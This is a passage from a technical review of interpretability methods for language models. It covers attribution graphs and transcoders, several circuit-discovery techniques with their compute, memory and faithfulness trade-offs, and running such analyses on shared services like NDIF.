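Once the dictionaries exist, Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are the active features at each token, the prompt's token vectors and the most likely next tokens. The graph also has an error node for each MLP output, which represents the part of that output the transcoder did not reconstruct.

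The program first runs the model on the prompt and saves its attention weights and the divisors used in layer normalisation. It then treats these numbers as constants. With the MLPs replaced by transcoders, every path from one feature to the next is now linear, so a gradient gives the exact effect instead of an estimate. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

edge weight = activation of s × (decoder vector of s · gradient of t's input)

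A CLT feature has several decoder vectors, and the program adds up their effects at all the layers before t.

Suppose the residual stream has two entries. A source feature has an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of (1, 0.5), so it adds (2, 1) to the stream. If the target's encoder vector is (0.5, 1) and nothing lies between them, the edge weight is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. If the target is instead at a later token, and the only connection is a head that copies the vector unchanged with an attention weight of 0.6, the edge weight is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The edge weights into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, apart from a constant bias.

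One backward pass from a target node computes the edges to it from all earlier nodes. The program therefore needs one pass for each active feature and each output token. EAP can score every edge with one backward pass because it measures effects only on the final output, whereas an attribution graph measures the effect of each feature on each later feature.

The full graph is too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs have around 100 active features per token, so a 16-token prompt has 1,600, with up to 1,600 × 1,599 / 2 ≈ 1.3 million edges between them. The program prunes this graph by estimating how much each node influences the output. It takes the absolute value of every edge and divides by the total for that target, so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

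A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the output receives 3 from feature B and −1 from feature C. Their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If B gets half of its input from feature E, then E's influence through B is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Before explaining the graph, researchers usually group similar features by hand, which takes considerable time.

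### Time and memory per graph

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open implementation that works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It runs on one GPU and loads the decoders from disk only when needed, so it uses about as much GPU memory as the model alone. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applies it to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The paper reports that its experiments need at least 40 GB of GPU memory and about 3 TB of disk space, and take around one GPU-day on an H200. They included graphs for up to 100 rhyming couplets per model, which suggests that each graph took a few minutes at most.

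The time and memory needed to build a graph grow quickly with prompt length, because a longer prompt has more active features and each backward pass has to process more tokens. The matrix of edge weights grows with the square of the number of features. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page gives a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes, and the program runs backward passes in batches of 256. To choose the nodes, it can start from the output and repeatedly trace back from the features that seem most influential so far.

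The table estimates the computing resources needed to build a graph for Llama 3-70B with per-layer transcoders. It assumes 50 active features per layer at each token, 4 bytes per edge weight, and backward passes that each take as much computation as a forward pass. The real passes should take less, because the gradient doesn't go through the MLPs.

| Prompt | Active features | Time for all features | Matrix for all features | Time for 7,500 features |
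|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 64,000 | 6 GPU-minutes | 16 GB | 42 GPU-seconds |
| 64 tokens | 256,000 | 1.6 GPU-hours | 262 GB | 2.8 GPU-minutes |
| 1,024 tokens | 4.1 million | 410 GPU-hours | 67 TB | 45 GPU-minutes |

The limit keeps the computation manageable even for the longest prompt, and a matrix for 7,500 features takes 225 MB. But on that prompt the program would trace back from fewer than 0.2% of the active features. It could miss an important feature if all the features connecting it to the output fell outside the limit. A CLT reduces the problem because it needs far fewer active features.

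Llama 3-70B is too large for most single GPUs, so running circuit-tracer on it would require compressing the weights or splitting the model across several GPUs. The published version didn't support splitting.

### Covering only part of the model

Training dictionaries for fewer layers greatly reduces the number of parameters to train. A CLT that covers k layers has k(k+3)/2 matrices. In a model with 80 layers of width 8,192, a CLT for four adjacent layers has 14 matrices, or 7.5 billion parameters at 65,536 features per layer, compared with 1.8 trillion for all 80 layers. Four layers are enough to study one step of a computation if a researcher already knows roughly where that step happens.

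Another option is to cover only the early layers. Llama 2-7B has 32 layers of width 4,096. A CLT for the first eight needs 11.8 billion parameters, compared with 150 billion for all 32, and producing its training data only requires running the model through the eighth layer. The graph could show how the model combines the pieces of a word or recognises a name, but not how it produces its answer. In the IOI task, for example, GPT-2 small's name mover heads are all in the last third of the layers.

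A third approach uses a few dictionaries to cover the whole depth of the model. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders, which reconstruct activations at several layers from one set of features. For each Gemma 3 model, they used four layers, at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. They had enough compute to do this even for the 27B model.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* uses separate SAEs at four points in the residual stream, about ten layers apart. An earlier method needed three SAEs per layer (for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream), or 240 for an 80-layer model. Using one every ten layers would reduce that to 8 and, at 65,536 features each, cut the number of SAE parameters from 258 billion to 8.6 billion. All the information that later layers receive passes through the residual stream, which limits the harm from the gaps between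 SAEs.

To find a circuit, the study trains a mask for each feature at each token position, gradually pushing the masks towards 0 or 1. Features outside the circuit take their average value for that position. As in Edge Pruning, training the masks together accounts for how features interact. The resulting circuits were more faithful than circuits of the same size found with integrated gradients. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

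One task was to predict what Python prints when a program looks up a name in a dictionary, which stores values under keys. If the name isn't one of the keys, the right answer is an error message. The circuit relied heavily on features that detect repeated words, which suggested a way to fool the model. When the researchers put the name among the values instead of the keys, it was still a repeated word, but looking it up should have caused an error. The model gave a 66% probability to the start of a number and only 8% to the error message. The explanation predicted a mistake that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit, which is good evidence for it.

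The method does not show how or where the model computes a feature. A name that appears in both the input and the output must have a feature in all four SAEs, even if the middle layers do nothing with it. The IOI circuit therefore contained many features for individual names and revealed little about the heads that select among those names.

Hu and colleagues instead cover every layer and reduce computation by modelling only what changed during fine-tuning. Their transcoders had 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for ordinary transcoders. The features explain only the difference between the original and fine-tuned models, so the method suits questions about what fine-tuning changed.

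Using the model's own neurons as nodes would avoid training. Ameisen and colleagues expect that graphs of neurons would also produce interesting results, and Hanna and Ameisen cite recent work suggesting that neurons alone may be enough to trace circuits. But these graphs would have more nodes, and the neurons would often be harder to label than features.

### What frozen attention hides

An attribution graph shows what information the attention heads moved, but not why they moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that a head attended to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt".

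The IOI task would have the same problem. A graph would show "John" passing from the prompt to the output but miss the heads that steer attention away from "Mary". Searches that patch heads and edges find these heads, so the older methods explain more for some tasks.

The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter "B" in the prompt. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

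Explaining attention weights requires examining pairs of features, because each weight depends on a query multiplied by a key. If two tokens each have 100 active features, there are up to 10,000 feature pairs per head, or 51 million across the 5,120 heads of an 80-layer model with 64 heads per layer. A 64-token prompt has 2,080 token pairs. Researchers are working on ways to make this manageable, and Neuronpedia now offers a tool from the OpenMOSS group that traces queries and keys and replaces attention layers with sparse ones.

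### What reconstruction errors hide

CLT-Forge's dictionaries explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The rest goes into error nodes, which affect later features but have no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. How much this matters depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

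Error nodes can also make a bad dictionary look good. A worse SAE leaves more information in the error node, so if error nodes don't count toward a circuit's size, the circuit needs fewer features to be faithful. This is why *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* leaves them out. It used only four SAEs, so the errors were small enough for the model to keep working, but errors accumulate when there is a dictionary at every layer. When Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer model with its MLPs replaced by their largest CLT and no error nodes, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts.

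Adding the errors back makes the outputs match exactly on the original prompt, but the replacement may still respond differently from the model when something changes. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The measured effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted, but the predictions were much worse many layers after the change than a few layers after it. This is a concern for deep models, where a path from input to output can pass through dozens of layers.

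A CLT can reconstruct every output well and still give the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* trained CLTs on a toy model that computes a logical formula in several steps. Because a CLT's features can write directly to later layers, it could replace a chain of steps with a sum of shorter paths that produced the same answer. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this, since skipping the intermediate steps leaves fewer features active. The paper also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer transcoders and CLTs sometimes gave very different explanations of the same behaviour. Per-layer transcoders may therefore be safer when the order of the steps matters, even though their graphs are larger.

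## Engineering measures that cut time and memory

The time and memory a search takes also depend on its implementation. Some engineering measures require extra computation or data transfer but leave the edge scores unchanged, apart from rounding. Others, such as lower precision and early filtering, can change which edges the search finds.

| Measure | What it saves | What it costs | Can it change the circuit? |
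|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | Time and memory | Precision | Yes |
| Filtering edges by gradient score | Time | Some needed edges | Yes |
| Splitting the model across GPUs | Memory per GPU | Transfers between GPUs | No |
| Gradient checkpointing | Memory | About one forward pass | No |
| Scoring edges layer by layer | Memory | Custom code | No |
| Smaller batches | Memory | Some GPU efficiency | No |
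| Moving data to host memory | GPU memory | Slow transfers | No |
| Using a shared service | The need to own GPUs | Queues and less control | No |

### Lower precision

ACDC runs the model once for every edge, so a faster forward pass speeds up the whole search. One way to speed up the pass is to store numbers in fewer bits. *PAHQ* first tried the simplest version, rounding all of GPT-2 small's weights and activations from 32 bits to 8. This lowered ACDC's area under the ROC curve on the IOI task, measured against the circuit found by hand, from 0.98 to 0.53, barely above chance.

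One cause is that small effects can round to zero, and the search then can't distinguish those edges from edges with no effect. The 8-bit format has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. *PAHQ* gives the format's smallest step as 2⁻⁶ ≈ 0.016, while ACDC often uses thresholds as low as 0.001.

The other cause is rounding in sums. With three bits for the digits, the only values available between 8 and 16 are whole numbers. If an entry in the residual stream is 8 and patching an edge adds 0.4, the sum rounds back to 8, and the later layers never receive the change.

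PAHQ (Per Attention Head Quantization) uses 32-bit precision for the head whose edge ACDC is testing, 8-bit for the other heads, and 16-bit for everything outside attention. The 32-bit weights stay in the computer's main memory until the GPU needs them. Because the next edge is known in advance, the program can copy that head's weights to the GPU while the 8-bit computation is running. Together, the two jobs take about as long as the slower one.

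The table gives results for IOI on GPT-2 small, using an H20 GPU.

| Version of ACDC | Time | GPU memory | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99 minutes | 6.23 GB | 0.98 |
| All 8-bit | 28 minutes | 4.15 GB | 0.53 |
| PAHQ | 21 minutes | 4.24 GB | 0.96 |

PAHQ took 79% less time than ordinary ACDC and used 32% less memory. Without overlapping copying and computing, it took 94 minutes, so nearly all the speedup depended on that overlap. Some of the speedup must also come from more efficient code, since PAHQ was faster than the all-8-bit version despite using higher precision. At 4 bits, the circuit's accuracy fell from 54% to 6%.

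The largest model tested was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. PAHQ's circuit for it had a KL divergence of 0.88 from the full model, compared with 3.92 for EAP's. Ordinary ACDC was too slow to run at this size, so the accuracy lost to PAHQ's lower precision is unknown. On GPT-2 small, PAHQ reached a KL divergence of 0.83 in 22 minutes. Edge Pruning took longer but reached lower values, 0.39 to 0.48 in roughly two hours and 0.19 to 0.27 in about three and a half.

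PAHQ would save much less on a 70-billion-parameter model. Its baseline uses 32 bits, but researchers usually run large models in 16 bits, and PAHQ reduces only the attention weights below that. In Llama 3-70B, attention has about 151 million of the 856 million weights in each layer, or 18%. Storing them in 8 bits saves 1 byte per weight across 80 layers, or about 12 GB out of 140 GB. If 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 16-bit, each forward pass takes about 9% less time, and testing every edge takes about 45,000 GPU-hours instead of 49,000.

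The method is also of little use for EAP, because EAP scores all the edges in one backward pass and would need every head in high precision at once.

### Filtering edges before training masks

Edge Pruning spends much of its time on edges that a quick gradient estimate could rule out. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) introduces HAP, which combines Edge Pruning with such an estimate, edge attribution patching (EAP). HAP scores every edge with EAP and discards those with low scores. It then trains masks for the remaining edges, using their EAP scores to set the starting values.

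HAP was tested on IOI in GPT-2 small with 200 training examples and one H100. All three circuits in the table leave out about 94% of the edges. Accuracy measures agreement with the circuit found by hand.

| Method | Time | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 seconds | 69.8% | 3.13 | Not reported |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 seconds | 77.2% | 3.48 | 0.190 |
| HAP | 1,579 seconds | 75.9% | 3.42 | 0.188 |

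HAP took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and produced a circuit that was nearly as good. The saving could be larger on a big model, where mixing the separate outputs takes most of the computation. If the filter kept 10% of the edges and the program skipped the rest efficiently, a training step on Llama 3-70B would take 5 + 4 × 0.46 ≈ 7 forward passes instead of 23, and the estimate for one circuit would fall from 12,000 GPU-hours to under 4,000. The real saving would probably be smaller, because GPUs handle scattered edges less efficiently than one large matrix multiplication.

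The filter can remove an edge the circuit needs, and mask training can't bring it back. In the IOI circuit, the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name work through the name movers and have low scores themselves. EAP lost some of these heads when it had to produce a small circuit directly. HAP kept them by using a lenient filter, which leaves more edges to train.

Gu and colleagues did not tune the filter's threshold, and they tested only one task, for which the circuit was already known, so they knew which heads to look for. On a new task, a researcher could at least measure the faithfulness of the filtered graph before training. A low score would mean that the filter was too strict, but the filter could have removed backup heads even if the score was high.

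### Splitting the model across GPUs

Llama 3-70B's weights take 140 GB, so most researchers have to divide them among several GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits every layer. With eight GPUs, each holds 8 of every layer's 64 heads and an eighth of every MLP, or 17.5 GB of weights in total. Pipeline parallelism instead gives each GPU ten consecutive layers.

Circuit discovery makes GPUs exchange more data than usual. In an ordinary pipeline, one GPU passes the next only the residual stream, which takes 16 KB per token. Edge-level methods also need the separate outputs of all earlier nodes, which take up to 85 MB per token, about 5,000 times as much.

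EAP can split these outputs across GPUs instead of storing a full copy on each. A dot product is a sum over the entries of two vectors, so each of eight GPUs can store an eighth of every output, about 11 MB per token, and compute its part of every edge score. The GPUs still have to exchange pieces of the outputs and gradients during the run, but they add up their partial scores only once, at the end.

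Splitting usually increases the total number of GPU-hours because GPUs spend some time waiting for data, as probably happened in the CodeLlama-13B runs.

### Recomputing activations and using small batches

Gradient checkpointing, which the CodeLlama-13B runs used, stores only one vector per token for each layer, plus the full 20 for the layer that the program is recomputing. For Llama 3-70B, this reduces storage per token from 80 × 20 = 1,600 vectors (26 MB) to 80 + 20 = 100 vectors (1.6 MB). The recomputation takes about one extra forward pass. In their lecture slides on memory offloading, Bhatele and Nichols also describe checkpointing as a trade of speed for memory.

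Checkpointing works less well for Edge Pruning, where copying the list of earlier outputs at all 80 layers takes about 240 GB for a 72-token prompt. Since the list only grows, a program could write every output into one array and have each layer read the part written so far. This would take about 6 GB, but it would need a custom backward pass because PyTorch, the standard neural network software, normally cannot compute gradients through an array that the program has since changed.

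Smaller batches also save memory without changing EAP's scores. Mask training can add up the gradients of several small batches before each update.

However, very small batches waste time because the GPU has to read every weight from memory for each batch, no matter how few tokens the batch contains. An H100 reads about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so reading a 16-bit weight takes 6 × 10⁻¹³ seconds. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOPs per second, using that weight for one token takes 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. The two times are equal at about 120 tokens, so two 64-token prompts are enough to keep the GPU reasonably busy.

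### A memory budget for 8 and 70 billion parameters

The table compares two ways of running EAP on 64-token prompts. The simple version processes 32 prompt pairs at once and keeps everything in GPU memory. The economical version processes two pairs at a time, uses gradient checkpointing, and discards each layer's gradients after scoring its edges. Both use 2 bytes per number and 4 bytes per edge score. All figures are in GB.

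| | Llama 3-8B, simple | Llama 3-8B, economical | Llama 3-70B, simple | Llama 3-70B, economical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16 | 16 | 140 | 140 |
| Separate node outputs | 17.7 | 1.1 | 174.5 | 10.9 |
| Activations for the backward pass | 10.7 | 0.1 | 53.7 | 0.2 |
| Gradients at node inputs | 52.1 | 0.1 | 518.1 | 0.4 |
| Edge scores | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 96.5 | 17.3 | 886.5 | 151.7 |

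The second row is the product of the number of outputs, the vector width, the bytes per value and the number of tokens. For the simple version, this is 1,057 × 4,096 × 2 × 2,048 ≈ 17.7 GB for the 8B model and 5,201 × 8,192 × 2 × 2,048 ≈ 174.5 GB for the 70B. The economical version keeps 128 tokens in memory instead of 2,048, and stores gradients for one layer's inputs (97 in the 8B model and 193 in the 70B) instead of all 3,105 or 15,441.

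With these measures, the 8B model fits on a 24 GB consumer GPU. The 70B model fits on two 80 GB GPUs instead of twelve, with about 8 GB to spare. The extra forward pass raises the time for 200 prompt pairs on the 70B model only from 34 to 39 GPU-seconds.

Weights now account for 92% of the 70B model's total memory, so any large further saving has to come from compressing them. Storing them in 4 bits would reduce the total to about 47 GB, small enough for one GPU, but the circuit found would describe the compressed model.

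### Moving data to host memory

Storing the separate outputs becomes a problem again with longer prompts. They take 87 GB for a single pair of 1,024-token prompts on Llama 3-70B. The program can move them to host memory, which is larger than GPU memory but much slower for the GPU to access.

PyTorch's *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training* (2026) describes how to choose which arrays to move to CPU memory during ordinary training. The program skips the last layer, whose activations the backward pass needs immediately, and ignores arrays smaller than 4,096 bytes. It then moves the largest arrays first until it reaches a set limit. In tests on eight H100s, transfers began to slow training once there were too many to finish while the computation ran.

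With EAP, moving data to and from host memory could easily take longer than the computation. Suppose the link carries 50 GB per second and the program runs the clean and corrupted prompts together, so that it moves only the differences between their outputs. Sending 85 MB there and back takes 3.4 milliseconds per token, while EAP's 8.6 forward passes take about 3.0 milliseconds. Even with perfect overlap, the transfers would slow the run slightly. With no overlap, the run would take more than twice as long as the computation alone.

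### Using models on a shared service

Researchers can also avoid hosting the model themselves. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers. Among those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, although much more capable open models were available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest this is partly because large models are difficult to run.

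NNsight is a Python library for reading and changing a model's activations with ordinary PyTorch code. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that keeps large open models loaded and runs researchers' NNsight code on them. NDIF executes each instruction when the model reaches the relevant layer, then returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Many users can share one copy of a model because their changes apply only to their own runs.

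Activation patching suits this arrangement because its three runs can go into a single request, as NNsight's guide shows. The researcher then queues only once, and the saved activation stays on the server. Users can also change individual operations inside a layer, write loops, and add their own components, such as a sparse autoencoder. NDIF suggests developing an experiment on a small local model and then running the same code remotely on a large one.

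Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed patching on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Running it remotely on NDIF added a roughly constant communication delay but was faster than running it locally for models with 3 billion parameters or more. NDIF users also don't have to wait for the weights to load.

Sending large activations back to the researcher would cancel this advantage. At 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of their tests, the separate outputs for a 64-token prompt on Llama 3-70B (5.5 GB) would take about 91 seconds to arrive. The finished EAP scores (159 MB) would take under 3 seconds, so the server should compute the edge scores.

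According to NDIF's *Get Started*, researchers can register for a free key, and the hosted models include DeepSeek-R1 models and several sizes of Llama 3.1. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at 16 bits each. NDIF lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs, which together have about 1,128 GB of memory, and six machines with four smaller A40s each. Access may depend on location, since the *Remote Execution* page in the documentation for another tool, lmprobe, says that NDIF accepts only users based in the United States. *eDIF* (2025) presents a European counterpart. Neither the library nor the service gives access to closed models such as Claude.

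### Edge scores on a shared service

EAP needs gradients, and sources disagree about whether NDIF supports them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include gradients among the operations NNsight offers, and NDIF's project page lists them alongside an easy switch from local to remote runs. But a third-party guide, Smithery's *nnsight remote interpretability*, says remote execution does not support gradients. NNsight's own guide explains how to compute them but gives no remote example. It would be sensible to test gradients on a small hosted model before planning a study that depends on them.

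Even if remote gradients work, EAP takes some programming, because the model's code doesn't treat edges as separate objects. An attention layer returns the sum of its heads' outputs, so the researcher has to take each head's result before the sum and multiply it by that head's output weights. To separate the heads' effects at their shared input, the researcher also has to take the gradient at each head's query, key and value and carry it back through the corresponding weights.

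These are ordinary matrix multiplications, which NNsight allows. The library requires users to read gradients from the last layer to the first, the order layer-by-layer scoring already uses. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* shows how to run several backward passes from one forward pass, as GradDrop does.

Software support for feature graphs is at an earlier stage. Hanna and colleagues planned to make circuit-tracer work with NDIF. A later release can use NNsight to run Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but its documentation describes the NNsight option as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient.

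The remaining limit is computing time. NDIF's eight H200s provide 8 × 24 = 192 GPU-hours a day for all users. If one researcher had the whole machine and it performed as assumed in the earlier estimates, 200 prompt pairs on Llama 3-70B would take these times:

| Search | GPU time | Time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 34 GPU-seconds | 4 seconds |
| Patching every head and MLP | 6.5 GPU-hours | 49 minutes |
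| Testing every edge | 49,000 GPU-hours | 255 days |

Node patching is therefore practical on a shared service, and so is EAP if the service supports gradients. Edge Pruning is impractical because finding one circuit would take 12,000 GPU-hours, or about two months of the machine's time.

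## What the cheaper methods lose in accuracy

EAP is faster than Edge Pruning, but whether it is the better choice depends on how faithful its circuits are. Bhaskar and colleagues measured faithfulness on GPT-2 small with one H100 GPU, using a version of the IOI task with 30 sentence templates. Each method had to remove 96.6% of the edges, leaving about 1,100. The table gives each circuit's KL divergence from the full model (lower is better) and the time needed to find it.

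| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 in 18,783 s | 0.88 in 40,759 s | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 in 21 s | 3.66 in 43 s | 3.78 in 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 in 2,756 s | 0.22 in 2,931 s | 0.20 in 3,042 s |

If the full model were certain of the right name, a circuit that split its probability evenly between the two names would have a KL divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Only Edge Pruning has a lower divergence. A circuit with a high KL divergence can still prefer the right name, though. Gu and colleagues' somewhat larger EAP circuit favoured the right name by 3.13 logits.

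EAP is 131 times as fast as Edge Pruning on 200 examples, but takes four times as long as Edge Pruning on 100,000. EAP processes every example once, so its time grows with the dataset. Edge Pruning trains for a fixed number of steps and processes about 96,000 examples in total, repeating them if the dataset is small. ACDC's time also grows with the dataset. At its measured rate, 100,000 examples would take about 109 days.

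Software probably explains much of the reversal. In GPT-2 small, EAP should need about 3.3 forward passes per example and Edge Pruning about 6. Gu and colleagues ran EAP on 200 examples in only 4 seconds, also on an H100. At that rate, 100,000 examples would take 2,000 seconds, less than Edge Pruning's 3,042. There is also little reason to run EAP on so many examples. More data can reduce sampling noise but not the error from EAP's approximation, and its circuits got slightly worse as the dataset grew.

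The loss depends on the task. EAP and ACDC found circuits about as faithful as Edge Pruning's on IOI sentences from a single template and on a task of choosing "he" or "she", unless the circuits were very small. When the IOI sentences came from 30 templates, Edge Pruning matched ACDC's faithfulness with 2.65 times fewer edges.

### Copying words in Pythia

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests gradient scores in somewhat larger models. For each of its 75 ACDC circuits for the word-copying task, it also ranked the edges with EAP-IG, using ten gradient steps, and kept the same number of edges as the ACDC circuit. In the four models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the EAP-IG circuits retained 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to reach half of the full model's accuracy, which in the larger models was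 14–27% of the graph.

The two methods also chose different edges. Their circuits shared 60% of their combined edges in the smallest model and 28% in the largest. Some of that disagreement comes from variation between runs, because repeated ACDC runs on the largest model shared only 38.5%.

This comparison favours ACDC in one respect, because ACDC's threshold set the circuit size. The highest-scoring edges may also not form a path from input to output. But when Wu and Barez compared simply ranking edges by score with growing a connected circuit backwards from the output, the two methods did about equally well on three tasks in GPT-2 small. For a 300,000-edge circuit in Llama 3.2-1B, growing a connected circuit took 730 seconds, while simple ranking took less than 0.1 seconds.

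ACDC's better circuits each took between 80 seconds and 3.5 hours to find on an A100. The software used only one batch of 64 to 256 prompts per search, although each training set had 1,050. At the usual rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOPs per second, the arithmetic for all 75 searches should therefore take about 6 GPU-hours, but the searches took 447. This gap is far wider than the ninefold gap calculated from the full training sets. Much of it probably comes from 32-bit arithmetic, which is slow on an A100.

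### One question at a time in Llama 3-8B

Wu and Barez look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. They score a circuit by

1 − |full model's score − circuit's score| / |full model's score − its score on the corrupted prompt|

and set negative results to 0. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. A circuit with a logit difference of 2 scores 0.5, and so does one with 4.

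In Llama 3-8B, they found circuits of 5,000 edges, or 0.3% of the graph, that scored 0.4 on average. Ordinary EAP-IG did not reach that score even with 300,000 edges. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.2-1B, their circuits of 5,000 edges scored about 0.6, and EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges, more than half the graph, to match that.

The small circuits also came from EAP-IG scores. GPT-4o reworded each multiple-choice question nine times, and the program scored the edges on each of the ten versions. It then built ten circuits, tested each on the original question and kept the best. This suggests that the gradient scores are accurate enough to find roughly the right edges, but too imprecise to reliably produce a working combination.

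The timings show which kind of extra computation helps. They are averages per circuit on astronomy questions in Llama 3.2-1B. The runs with rewordings use 20 gradient steps for each version.

| Procedure | Time per circuit |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 4.3 s |
| EAP-IG, 20 steps | 9.5 s |
| EAP-IG, 100 steps | 27.9 s |
| EAP-IG, 500 steps | 120.2 s |
| EAP-IG, 1,000 steps | 237.5 s |
| Best of 2 (one rewording) | 25.4 s |
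| Best of 5 (four rewordings) | 66.0 s |
| Best of 10 (nine rewordings) | 132.0 s |

Even 1,000 steps did not fix EAP-IG's circuits, and averaging the scores over the rewordings did not help either. Testing ten candidates did much better and took about half as long as running the 1,000 steps.

Some of the gain must be luck, because the program selects the best of ten circuits by the same score that Wu and Barez report. When they took the best of ten random circuits, the score stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so luck alone doesn't explain the 5,000-edge results. A researcher who used only EAP-IG could easily have concluded that the model spreads its computation over a fifth of its edges or more.

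### The benchmark's largest models

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues seems more favourable to gradient methods. The table gives its scores (zero is best) for Llama 3.1-8B, the largest model tested.

| Task | Random edges | Attribution patching of nodes | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Questions about colours | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
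| Easier science questions | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Harder science questions | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

EAP matches or beats EAP-IG on four of the five tasks, although EAP-IG computes five gradients instead of one. On IOI in the much smaller Qwen-2.5-0.5B, EAP-IG was clearly better (0.02 against 0.15), so the extra gradients don't become reliably more useful as models grow. Scoring nodes does much worse, partly because the benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing edges when it measures circuit size.

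The benchmark has no results for several of the more computationally demanding methods on its two largest models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1-8B. Patching every edge took too long, as did a variant of EAP that first learns the best replacement values for removed edges. Uniform gradient sampling, which trains edge masks, needed too much memory. The results for these two models therefore only compare the less demanding methods with one another.

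The scoring also gives little weight to small circuits. Sizes run from 0.1% to 100% of the edges on a linear scale, so half the score comes from circuits that keep more than half the graph. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at 0.5% of the edges or fewer and everything at 1% or more, its error would be about 0.004 + 0.005/2 = 0.0065, which rounds to 0.01. In Llama 3.1-8B, 0.5% is about 8,000 edges, more than Wu and Barez's small circuits contain. EAP-IG can therefore score very well on this benchmark even if it fails on circuits small enough that a person might be able to explain them.

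The benchmark also includes a small model that the researchers trained to perform IOI with a known circuit. They measured how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the rest, using the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance). Measuring each edge's effect exactly does not guarantee a good circuit, since patching every edge scored 0.28, while EAP and EAP-IG scored 0.71 to 0.81.

### When components cover for each other

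Exact measurements can mislead because a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this dependence by patching each component in both directions:

interaction = effect of corrupting it in the clean run − effect of restoring it in the corrupted run

Suppose either of two heads is enough to raise the logit difference by 3, and having both adds nothing more. Corrupting one head in the clean run then has no effect, while restoring one in the corrupted run adds 3, so the interaction is −3. If the heads instead work only together, corrupting one lowers the logit difference by 3 and restoring one has no effect, so the interaction is +3. A method that only corrupts heads, or only restores them, therefore underestimates the importance of one of these pairs.

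The two directions can rank heads very differently. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but only 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15. On a task where the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996.

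The interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the corruption changes the component, how far it changes everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later layers curve. Closely matched prompts make single scores more reliable because they reduce the first two quantities, and they require no extra computation.

The total effect of corrupting a set of components is the sum of their single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. For the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, that is 2²⁶ − 27 ≈ 67 million interaction terms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting those 26 heads lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, while corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68.

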